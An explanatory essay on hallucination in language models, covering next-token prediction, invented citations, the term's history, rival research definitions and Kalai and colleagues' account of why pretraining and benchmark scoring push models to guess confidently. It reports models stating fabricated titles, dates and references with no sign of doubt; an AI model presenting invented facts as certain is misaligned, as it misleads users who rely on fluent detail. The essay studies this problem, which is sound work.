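# Hallucination in language models: what the term covers, and whether repeated falsehoods can become established facts

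## How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, over and over, which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Sometimes a model states something false in the same even, well-formed prose as everything else, and researchers call this hallucination. In the broad sense of the word, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact with no sign of doubt. (Narrower senses exist, and researchers argue about them.)

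Invented references are a familiar kind of falsehood. If a user asks for a paper on how church bells affect hedgehogs, a chatbot might cite a nonexistent one called "Effects of Church Bell Noise on Nocturnal Activity in Urban Hedgehogs". It might attribute the paper to two real urban wildlife researchers and add a year and a respectable ecology journal.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case much like the hedgehog example. In May 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning. Each title would suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field, but all three were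 wrong, as were the years given with them. Those models are now old, but the problem persists, as reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026).

### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the procedure with single letters instead, and with an older kind of neural network than today's chatbots use, but the principle carries over. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Karpathy's example has an alphabet of four letters (h, e, l, o) and one training text, "hello". Given "h", the untrained network produces a score for each possible next letter: 1.0 for "h", 2.2 for "e", −3.0 for "l" and 4.1 for "o". A standard formula, the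 softmax, turns each score $s_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

That works out to about 84% for "o" and 13% for "e". The next letter in the training text is "e", so the training procedure calculates how each weight influenced the scores, then adjusts all the weights a little to raise the score for "e" slightly (to 2.3, say) and lower the scores for the other letters slightly. After many rounds of this, the predictions match the text.

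To generate new text, the program skips the correction step. It draws a letter at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its answer in the same way, with a far larger vocabulary and network.

In the hedgehog case, the text so far is the user's request, and a sentence introducing a reference is a likely continuation. "Effects of" is a likely start for the title because so many ecology titles begin that way, and once "Effects of Church Bell" is in place, "Noise" becomes likely too. A surname comes next, and surnames that occur near "urban" and "hedgehog" in the training text are more likely. A year follows, then a journal. The program never looks anything up. If the paper existed and hundreds of others cited it, the same procedure would probably reproduce the real title, because that exact string of tokens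 would have appeared many times in training. Since nobody wrote the paper, there is no such string, so the probability is spread over many titles of the right form and the program draws one of them.

A model asked the same question again may well give a different answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

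It's tempting to blame the dice here, and developers can indeed turn the randomness down, with a setting called temperature. But a program that always takes the likeliest token ends up with the likeliest title, which is no more real than the others. (In Karpathy's experiments, a network trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham, with the temperature near zero, went round in circles on the phrase "they were all the same thing".)

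Karpathy's networks had already produced a crude version of the hedgehog paper. He trained one on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, and its output included a web address that doesn't exist ("the model just hallucinated it", he wrote) and a journal citation in Wikipedia's template, with "Cerling Nonforest Department" in one of the fields. The citation had the right form, but in 2015 the contents still showed that it was fake.

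### Collected text, then graded answers

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. The first is pretraining, which is Karpathy's procedure at enormous scale. The developer collects text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Each prediction is scored by the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Truth affects this training only through what people wrote, so a popular myth counts as much as a correct sentence that occurs equally often.

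Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would produce errors even if its training text contained no mistakes, especially about facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear, such as birthdays. They attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever the model's architecture. They reject the popular idea that generating text word by word causes them, since people also speak one word at a time.

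Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant. People or automated tests grade the model's answers to many prompts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly graded ones more probable. A model could learn at this stage to reply that it knows of no paper on hedgehogs and bells. Post-training does help to some extent. Kalai and colleagues cite several techniques that reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

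They object to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and declining scores none, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of being right. On this argument, a developer who tunes a model to score well on such tests also tunes it to invent things like the hedgehog paper.

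### Why good prose proves nothing

Readers take correct technical vocabulary, exact dates and the names of relevant journals as signs that a writer knows the subject. This is sensible with human writers, because people who can supply such details have usually done the reading. A language model produces them from patterns in text, whether or not what it states is true. These signs can therefore mislead readers on narrow subjects, where readers rely on them most because they can't judge the claims independently.

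Machine translation offers a way to measure the gap, because a judge can rate a translation's fluency and accuracy separately. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared neural systems with older statistical ones. On the type of text used in training, annotators found content unrelated to the original in only 1% to 2% of the sampled translations. On unfamiliar types of text, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. The difference was largest for text from the Koran, where annotators found 36% of the neural translations fluent and only 2% of the statistical ones.

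The statistical systems were the more accurate of the two on the unfamiliar text, so a reader who chose between them by the quality of the English would have chosen the less accurate kind. These systems date from 2019, and the percentages don't measure how often a current chatbot errs, but the lesson that fluent text can be inaccurate doesn't depend on them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same point about translation, that near-human fluency "creates the danger of misinforming users" when the content doesn't match the source.

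Fabricated references are another example. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One is to "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2", by N. Nanda, 2023. Neel Nanda is a well-known researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He published several related works that year, but no paper with this title exists. Other fabrications were much more obvious. Two citations in published papers still had the placeholder "Firstname Lastname" instead of an author's name, and neither the papers' authors nor the reviewers caught it.

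The only reliable check, then, is to look the thing up, but a hasty look can mislead too. The biomedical researchers behind the 26-model comparison had earlier found that some references in published papers had invented titles and authors but identifiers that led to real, unrelated papers. The reader therefore has to compare the title as well as open the link.

### When the model can search

Kalai's three chatbots answered without searching the web. Many chatbots now search first, which developers call retrieval. A program around the model sends a query to a search engine, collects text from the results, and adds it to the model's input next to the user's question. The model then predicts its answer as before, but text copied from the supplied pages is now a very likely continuation. The University of Cambridge (2023) reported that engineers at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were working on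 a version of this called "grounding", which checks a model's output against reliable sources or web searches.

Retrieval helps a good deal with a question like the one about Kalai's dissertation, because the answer is in a library catalogue. A search for the hedgehog paper should find nothing, and the best outcome is for the chatbot to report that. The model may still invent a title. It may also cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't contain.

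Less obviously, a model can state a falsehood by accurately repeating a false source. Suppose the first user published an online article containing the hedgehog reference. A second user asks the same question, the search finds the article, and the model copies the reference exactly. The second user receives the same false answer as the first, but with a working link. A check that compares the answer with the linked page will not detect the error, because the two match.

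Pages like this exist. The earlier audit by the same biomedical researchers flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. Because of how retrieval works, a chatbot can pick one of them up, but how often this happens is harder to determine.

### Where the word came from

"Hallucinate" entered English in the 16th century, when it meant "to be mistaken". Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) cites its use in a satirical broadside of 1540. In 1646, the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for seeing things wrongly. The chatbot sense is therefore fairly close to the oldest one, though the computer scientists who adopted the word mostly had eyesight in mind.

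Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found that the term has two separate histories in computing, one of them in work on text. In 1982 John Tait described a program called FRUMP, which tended to find in a text whatever it was built to expect, regardless of what the text contained. He named the problem "the hallucination of matches". Tait objected less to the mistakes than to the program giving no indication that it had had any difficulty, and he thought it would have done better to return no analysis at all.

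The other use of the word comes from work on images, where it was a compliment, or at least not an insult. In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness built a network that turned random input into clean fingerprint-like patterns, and he called that stage "hallucination". *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described a method for enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance pictures. The method turned two or three images into one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's project page describes the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". Pearson would like chatbot users to adopt this older sense because it applies to everything the system produces, right or wrong. That fits how a language model works, since it produces real and invented titles by the same procedure.

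The unfavourable sense of "hallucination" took hold in machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats this as the original notion, while other accounts credit a 2015 post by Karpathy. Tait and Mjolsness reject both origins, and Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces the term to models of biological neurons in the 1970s.

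The public then learned the word through chatbots. Meta warned in 2021 that its BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, and in November 2022 it gave a similar warning about Galactica, a model for scientific text that it withdrew within days. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, collected 333 definitions from literature up to October 2023 and found hardly any from outside computer science before ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Grammarphobia reported that no standard dictionary had the new sense. By the end of the year, the Cambridge Dictionary had added it and made "hallucinate" its word of the year.

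Cambridge defines an artificial intelligence as hallucinating when "it produces false information". This leaves out Tait's complaint, since it covers a false answer full of warnings as well as a confident one. It also covers the second user's hedgehog reference, which the model copied accurately from a page. The invented paper raises two questions, the first of which is whether one word should cover all of these cases, along with a translation that has nothing to do with its original.

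The second question, whether repeated falsehoods can become established facts, concerns what happens after the model answers. The user may look for the paper, fail to find it and forget about it. Or someone may cite it in an article, and other articles may repeat the citation, until people and institutions rely on it and an ordinary correction no longer gets rid of it. Repeated citation can't make the hedgehog study exist. But some claims, such as the claim that a piece of paper is money, are true because people accept them, and it isn't obvious in advance which falsehoods could become true in this way.

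## What researchers count as a hallucination

Suppose that in December 2024 someone asks a chatbot where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training text ends in September 2023, and it answers "Tokyo", the host of the previous Games, instead of "Paris". Many researchers would call this a hallucination, but *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example to argue that such an answer isn't one.

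A few other answers to the same question help to tell the definitions apart. The model might answer "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, or "I'm not sure, perhaps Tokyo". The user might also paste in a document according to which the latest Games took place on Mars. The model could then follow the document and answer "Mars", or ignore it and answer "Paris". (It could have picked up Paris from its training text, because the organisers announced the 2024 host years in advance.)

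### Unfaithful to the source

Researchers working on automatic summaries used the word much as machine translation researchers did, for anything in a summary that the article didn't support. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a claim is true in the wider world. "Paris" counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, and "Mars" doesn't count. The definition can't be applied to "Tokyo" or "Cape Town" if the user supplied no document to compare them with.

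These researchers also distinguished two ways of departing from a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine would contain an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary instead added that Merck makes the vaccine, and the article never mentioned Merck, the addition would be extrinsic, even though it's true.

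In 2020 there was a good practical reason to count even true statements as hallucinations when the source didn't support them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were extrinsic, meaning that they added information missing from the source. These additions could have been harmless background knowledge, but over 90% were wrong, so a rule against all unsupported additions would seldom have penalised a true statement. The 90% figure probably doesn't apply to current models, which learn far more background knowledge in training. Even in 2020, the systems built on pretrained models had the highest share of true additions.

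### Factuality and faithfulness

People mostly ask chatbots questions without supplying a source text, and a definition that can't be applied to "Cape Town" is of little use in those cases. According to Bang and colleagues, two much-cited surveys from 2023 widened the term to include errors about the world. Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into failures of factuality (disagreement with the facts) and failures of faithfulness (disagreement with the user's instructions, with the supplied text, or within the answer itself). Zhang and colleagues sorted them by whether the output conflicts with the input, the model's own earlier output, or established knowledge.

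This approach counts either kind of failure as a hallucination, so it includes nearly everything on the Olympics list. "Tokyo", "Cape Town" and "Mars" are false, and "Paris" departs from the document. When the model is given the document, any one-word answer counts as a hallucination. To avoid one, the model would have to reply that the Games were on Mars according to the document but actually took place in Paris.

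### HalluLens and the training text

Bang and colleagues think it was a mistake to treat factual errors as a kind of hallucination. They point out that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and that people may disagree about which one to use. They define hallucination by comparing the output with the model's training text and input. "Tokyo" agrees with the training text, so they class it as a factual error rather than a hallucination. "Cape Town" is a hallucination because it agrees with nothing the model received. "Paris" is also a hallucination, despite being true, because it contradicts the document.

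HalluLens keeps the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes what "extrinsic" means. In the older sense, a statement is extrinsic if the supplied source can't verify it, regardless of the training text. In HalluLens, a hallucination is extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training text. The sentence about Merck is extrinsic in the older sense, but not in the HalluLens sense if the training text names Merck as the manufacturer. If anything, it would be intrinsic in HalluLens, where that category covers statements that the input doesn't support as well as those it contradicts. Cossio makes the term less clear still by describing extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data "or reality".

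Under the HalluLens definition, a model can repeat a myth from its training text without hallucinating, because support from any part of that text is enough. This separates hallucination from missing knowledge, which needs a different remedy. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but it still lacks the fact, which retrieval can supply.

The definition is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training text, so HalluLens uses stand-ins for it. One test has 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most leading models have trained on it. Another has questions about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which presumably no training text mentions. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined to answer only 4% of the time, and 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. The largest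 Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, declined 57% of the time, and 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. Llama had the lower hallucination rate, but it answered only 32% of all the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A wrong answer to a Wikipedia question is nearly always a factual error too, so this test doesn't separate hallucination from factual error as cleanly as the definition does.

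Some papers have adopted this distinction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, uses the HalluLens tests for extrinsic hallucination and RAGTruth for intrinsic hallucination. RAGTruth is a collection of answers based on retrieved documents in which people marked the hallucinated words.

### Confident and wrong

None of these definitions depends much on tone. A researcher who checks only the name of the city would grade "Tokyo" and "perhaps Tokyo" the same way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident incorrect responses, where "confident" means only that the response doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. Researchers have often required a hallucination to be plausible, but current models write fluently by default, so that requirement excludes almost nothing.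 Kim and colleagues add that a confident error is more dangerous than a hedged one because the reader has no cue to check it.

Applied to the five answers, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Answer | Unfaithful to the source | Any factual error | HalluLens | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo" | no source | yes | no | yes |
| "I'm not sure, perhaps Tokyo" | no source | yes | no | no |
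| "Cape Town" | no source | yes | yes | yes |
| "Mars", with the document | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Paris", with the document | yes | no | yes | no |

Only "Cape Town" counts as a hallucination under every definition that gives a verdict on it. The last column uses the real world as the standard of correctness. If a researcher used the document instead, the verdicts on "Mars" and "Paris" would be swapped.

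### What 91 papers meant by the word

Kim and colleagues examined the definitions used in the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined a hallucination as any factual error, even one the model stated tentatively. Another 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

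They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new scheme. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

The gap between the field's advice and its practice may be smaller than it seems, because "uncertainty" in this survey covers both a model's admission that it might be wrong and a researcher's statistical estimate of how unsure the model is. A researcher could use such estimates to find hallucinations and still agree without contradiction that "I don't know" isn't one. The sample is also small.

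The audit's percentages also depend on judgement calls. Kim and colleagues classify HalluLens under "any factual error", although its central argument is that factual error and hallucination differ. The 35% figure also combines "confident" and "plausible", which Kim and colleagues themselves distinguish. The audit is good evidence that the definitions conflict, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

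### Asking again in other words

A model may make a confident error because it lacks the fact, or because the prompt doesn't bring out a fact that its weights encode. Of the 31 papers that Kim and colleagues followed through every stage of the audit, 14 concluded that the model couldn't fix its errors, or couldn't fix them fully, without outside knowledge or retraining. Most of those 14 hadn't tested whether rewording the prompt would be enough.

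Kim and colleagues propose to test this by repeating the question. They reword it without adding hints, vary the instructions that go with it, and change decoding settings such as temperature. If the model answers the original prompt correctly, there is nothing to label. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, where $c$ ranges over the original prompt and all the variants, and "unc" marks a response that expresses uncertainty:

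$$\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic illusion:}&\quad \exists c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=1\\
\text{expressed uncertainty:}&\quad \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=0\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \mathrm{unc}(c)=1\\
\text{confabulation:}&\quad \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=0\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{unc}(c)=0
\end{aligned}$$

Kim and colleagues count two kinds of error as hallucinations: semantic illusions, which at least one variant corrects, and confabulations, which no variant corrects and which come with no hedging in any of the model's output. If no variant corrects the error but the output contains a hedge at least once, they label it expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

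The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly, for errors that persist through every rewording.

If the model answers "Tokyo" to every permitted rewording of the Olympics question, the error is a confabulation in this narrow sense. "Which city hosted the 2024 Games?" might well get the answer "Paris", but it isn't a permitted rewording, because the year is a hint. Kim and colleagues name missing recent information as a typical cause of confabulation. So Bang and colleagues exempt an answer that Kim and colleagues treat as a standard case of hallucination.

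Each label applies to a question as a whole rather than to a single answer. If a model tells a user flatly that the Games took place in Tokyo, answers none of the rewordings correctly, and replies to one of them that it doesn't know, the label is expressed uncertainty, and the flat statement no longer counts as a hallucination. If the model instead replies "I don't know" to the original question and "Paris" to a rewording, the label is semantic illusion, which does count as a hallucination. Both results fit badly with a definition that depends on whether the reader gets a warning.

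### How many rewordings are enough

The labels also depend on which variants the researcher tries. One more rewording may produce a correct answer, which changes the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, and no further rewording can change it back. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the measured rate of confabulation as an upper limit on how often the model can't produce the fact.

Kim and colleagues tested how many paraphrases are needed for stable labels by drawing smaller samples from a pool of 30. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those from the full pool at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the decoding settings changed, Llama's responses matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers recommend using about ten paraphrases, with the temperature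 at or near zero.

A single correct answer is thin evidence that a model has a fact, though. In the full test, 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 attempts per question. A model that had no idea of Adam Kalai's birthday, and picked a date at random each time, would hit the right one at least once with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{450}\approx 0.71$$

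and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. With ten attempts the probability is under 3%, which is another reason to prefer the shorter test. Real models don't guess this evenly, and luck can't explain most of the results. For half of the semantic illusions, at least 17% of the variants (in Gemma) or 13% (in Llama) brought out the right answer. Still, those are low rates for something that the model supposedly knows.

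### Fourteen methods, tested again

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some check several answers for agreement, some examine the model's internal activity, and some bring in outside knowledge. The test questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two collections of factual questions, and the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Both models are small, and neither had access to a search engine or documents when it made the original errors.

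Of the questions that the models got wrong, 62% counted as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. With this instruction, the models admitted ignorance under at least one wording on most of the questions that had counted as confabulations. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

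The methods were much better at correcting semantic illusions than confabulations. Those that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations. Only the methods with outside knowledge did substantially better on confabulations, and they corrected only about 20%.

Part of this follows from the labels, since a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't use rewording. The reply is fair, but a method that adds no information would probably struggle anyway with questions the model has already failed hundreds of times. It is more surprising that methods that add outside knowledge also did poorly, which suggests that they often fail to supply the particular fact the model lacks.

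Detection results were less clear. Seven of the methods use uncertainty to give each response a hallucination score between 0 and 1. Without the invitation to admit ignorance, the average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly pick up responses that aren't hallucinations. The averages support this, but the standard deviations between methods range from 0.20 to 0.25, which is larger than the differences between the averages. And because each label applies to a question rather than a response, some responses in the "expressed uncertainty" group may have been falsehoods that a detector was right to flag. With the invitation, the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained.

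Results also depended on which signs of doubt a method used. Hedging in the wording was the best indicator of expressed uncertainty but the worst of confabulation, which by definition contains no hedging. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those using signals from inside the network did best on confabulations. Comparing several answers led to the most corrections of semantic illusions.

### A word for any mistake

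Outside research, people use the word even more broadly. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, complained in 2025 that it "has become nearly worthless in the LLM discourse". The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the complaint on his blog, had noticed the same trend. Caulfield wants to keep the word for claims with no basis in any known source. As an example of misuse, he cited its application to a Google chatbot that sometimes repeated misinformation about a photograph. In his view the chatbot hadn't hallucinated, because it had correctly summarised a false web page.

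Researchers have also stretched the term. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 types of hallucination, including leaving out details from a source, repeating oneself, and getting the length, format or tone wrong, so a 300-word reply to a request for 200 words counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues trained a system to detect all 11 types, and it distinguished hallucinated from sound output correctly 89% of the time on their own test set. But it often missed plain factual errors. On the two types of factual error closest to the everyday meaning of hallucination, it scored about 36 and 27 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

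The formal definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It uses $F(q)$ for the set of acceptable responses to a query $q$ and counts any response outside that set as a hallucination. (Proofs that hallucination is inevitable use a similarly wide definition, which counts any mismatch with the one correct output.) Taken literally, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the formula even counts a correct answer as a hallucination if its wording isn't in the set. They also recognise a "procedural" hallucination, in which everything the model states is true but the model reached it through bad reasoning or without support from its training text. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly would then have hallucinated. This seems inconsistent with their own formula, since the correct date is surely an acceptable response.

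A difficulty with Caulfield's narrow sense came up in December 2024, when Google's search summary gave a plot and release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. The summary had drawn on a wiki where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. Willison called this a hallucination, and some readers objected that the model had only summarised the page it was given. He agreed that it wasn't a classic case, but he kept the word for Google's system as a whole because the system was still producing untrue statements about the world. Whether the falsehood began in the model or on the page matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the system, but a parent looking for the film is equally misled either way, like the user who receives a hedgehog reference copied from someone's article.

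### The case for a broad term

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* defends a broad use of the word, as long as researchers state what they are measuring against. In its opening example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies answers to general questions might not, because it's true.

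Under this proposal, researchers would specify three things before counting hallucinations: which world the claims must match (a document, a database, real life), how much of that world the model had access to, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For the Olympics question, a researcher would have to choose between the pasted document and the real world, and that choice would determine whether "Mars" or "Paris" counts as the hallucination. If a paper then claimed that a technique reduces hallucinations by 40%, readers would know what had been counted and could check whether another group had measured the same thing.

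There is also a practical argument that the word is too well established to replace. The broad definition still excludes some mistakes. For example, a program that operates web pages hallucinates if it reports clicking a "Submit" button that doesn't exist, but makes a planning error if it reads the page correctly and chooses a poor plan.

The boundary is less clear when training has rewarded a model for sounding sure. *A Unified Definition* excludes such cases as errors of incentive, but its formula applies to any false claim in the output, and a reader can't tell from the output what caused the error. Answers to questions about the world at large are also hard to check, because nobody has a complete record of the truth. The paper proposes using a bounded source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, so the test measures agreement with that source.

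I would expect the broad and strict definitions to disagree most about hedged answers, but they turn out to be fairly close.

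## Why models answer confidently when they do not know

DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday when it could have answered "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers to pretraining, which produces a model that makes up some dates, and to the tests developers use afterwards, which reward the model for continuing to guess.

### Telling true statements from false ones

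The argument about pretraining begins with a task that looks easier than answering questions. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a program receives a mix of statements, half true and half false, and has to label each one valid or invalid. Statements about spelling are fairly easy to label because a program can learn patterns from some words and apply them to others. Birthdays have no such pattern, so if Otto Marrow (an invented person) never appears in the training text, a program can't learn from it to tell "Otto Marrow was born on 4 March" from the same sentence with 5 March.

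A language model can do this labelling too, since it gives every statement a probability. It can label a statement valid if the probability is above some threshold. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

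Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the mixed statements that the model labels wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The proof considers two kinds of mislabelling. A false statement labelled "valid" has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if a tenth of all false statements get that label, the model produces one of them at least a tenth of the time. If true statements labelled "invalid" make up a tenth of the source, then, apart from the gap $\delta$, a tenth of the model's output must be statements with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. True statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, and the rest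 is false. Adding the two kinds of mislabelling gives the inequality, with the factor 2 because each kind concerns only half of the mixture.

For people like Otto, a model at best mislabels about half of the mixture. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny. If $\delta$ is also small, nearly everything the model produces about their birthdays is false.

We can expect a small $\delta$ after pretraining. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.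 Post-training can undo this calibration because it optimises for something other than prediction.

The inequality also covers mistakes that don't come from a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being badly suited to the task, since it receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. Reasoning can't supply a missing fact such as Otto's birthday, but it can help here. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts one.

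### Birthdays that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Eighty million of them repeat the birthdays of famous people. The other 20 million each give a birthday that appears nowhere else, like that of Otto's sister Ilse, which is in a single obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of statements that give such a birthday, here 20%. The share of people is much larger. If there are a million famous people, those like Ilse make up about 95% of everyone mentioned.

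The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the text. Deleting one of the 100 million statements at random would have a 20% chance of removing its subject from the text altogether. By the same reasoning, one more statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about someone new, like Otto. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

A calibrated model gives dates for people like Otto about as often as the source does, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

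$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of training statements, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, here the 364 wrong dates. With $\delta$ moved to the other side, the invented example gives

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta$$

so a calibrated model would give a false date in at least 18% of its responses to birthday questions. The bound needs a large $N$. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the fraction containing $N$ is about 0.9 and the bound becomes useless.

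The theorem holds even if the model gets Ilse's birthday right. A program that memorised every date, including Ilse's, and guessed only for people like Otto would still be wrong about 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated program can achieve about this error rate, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

Real models memorise much less reliably. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references without a search tool, and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Only 15 were entirely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the papers that existed, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, a rough measure of how often a paper appears in the training text. The model reproduced references nearly word for word only at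 around 1,200 citations. It learned titles and first authors with far less repetition than journals and page numbers. A hundred references from one older model can't fix these thresholds precisely, but they suggest that a model can see a fact many times in training and still get it wrong.

The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other, that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where the text has mistakes or the wording varies, which seems right. They also expect more errors where the questions differ from the training text, but that depends on how they differ. For example, a chatbot whose users ask mainly about Einstein will give fewer false birthdays than the bound implies.

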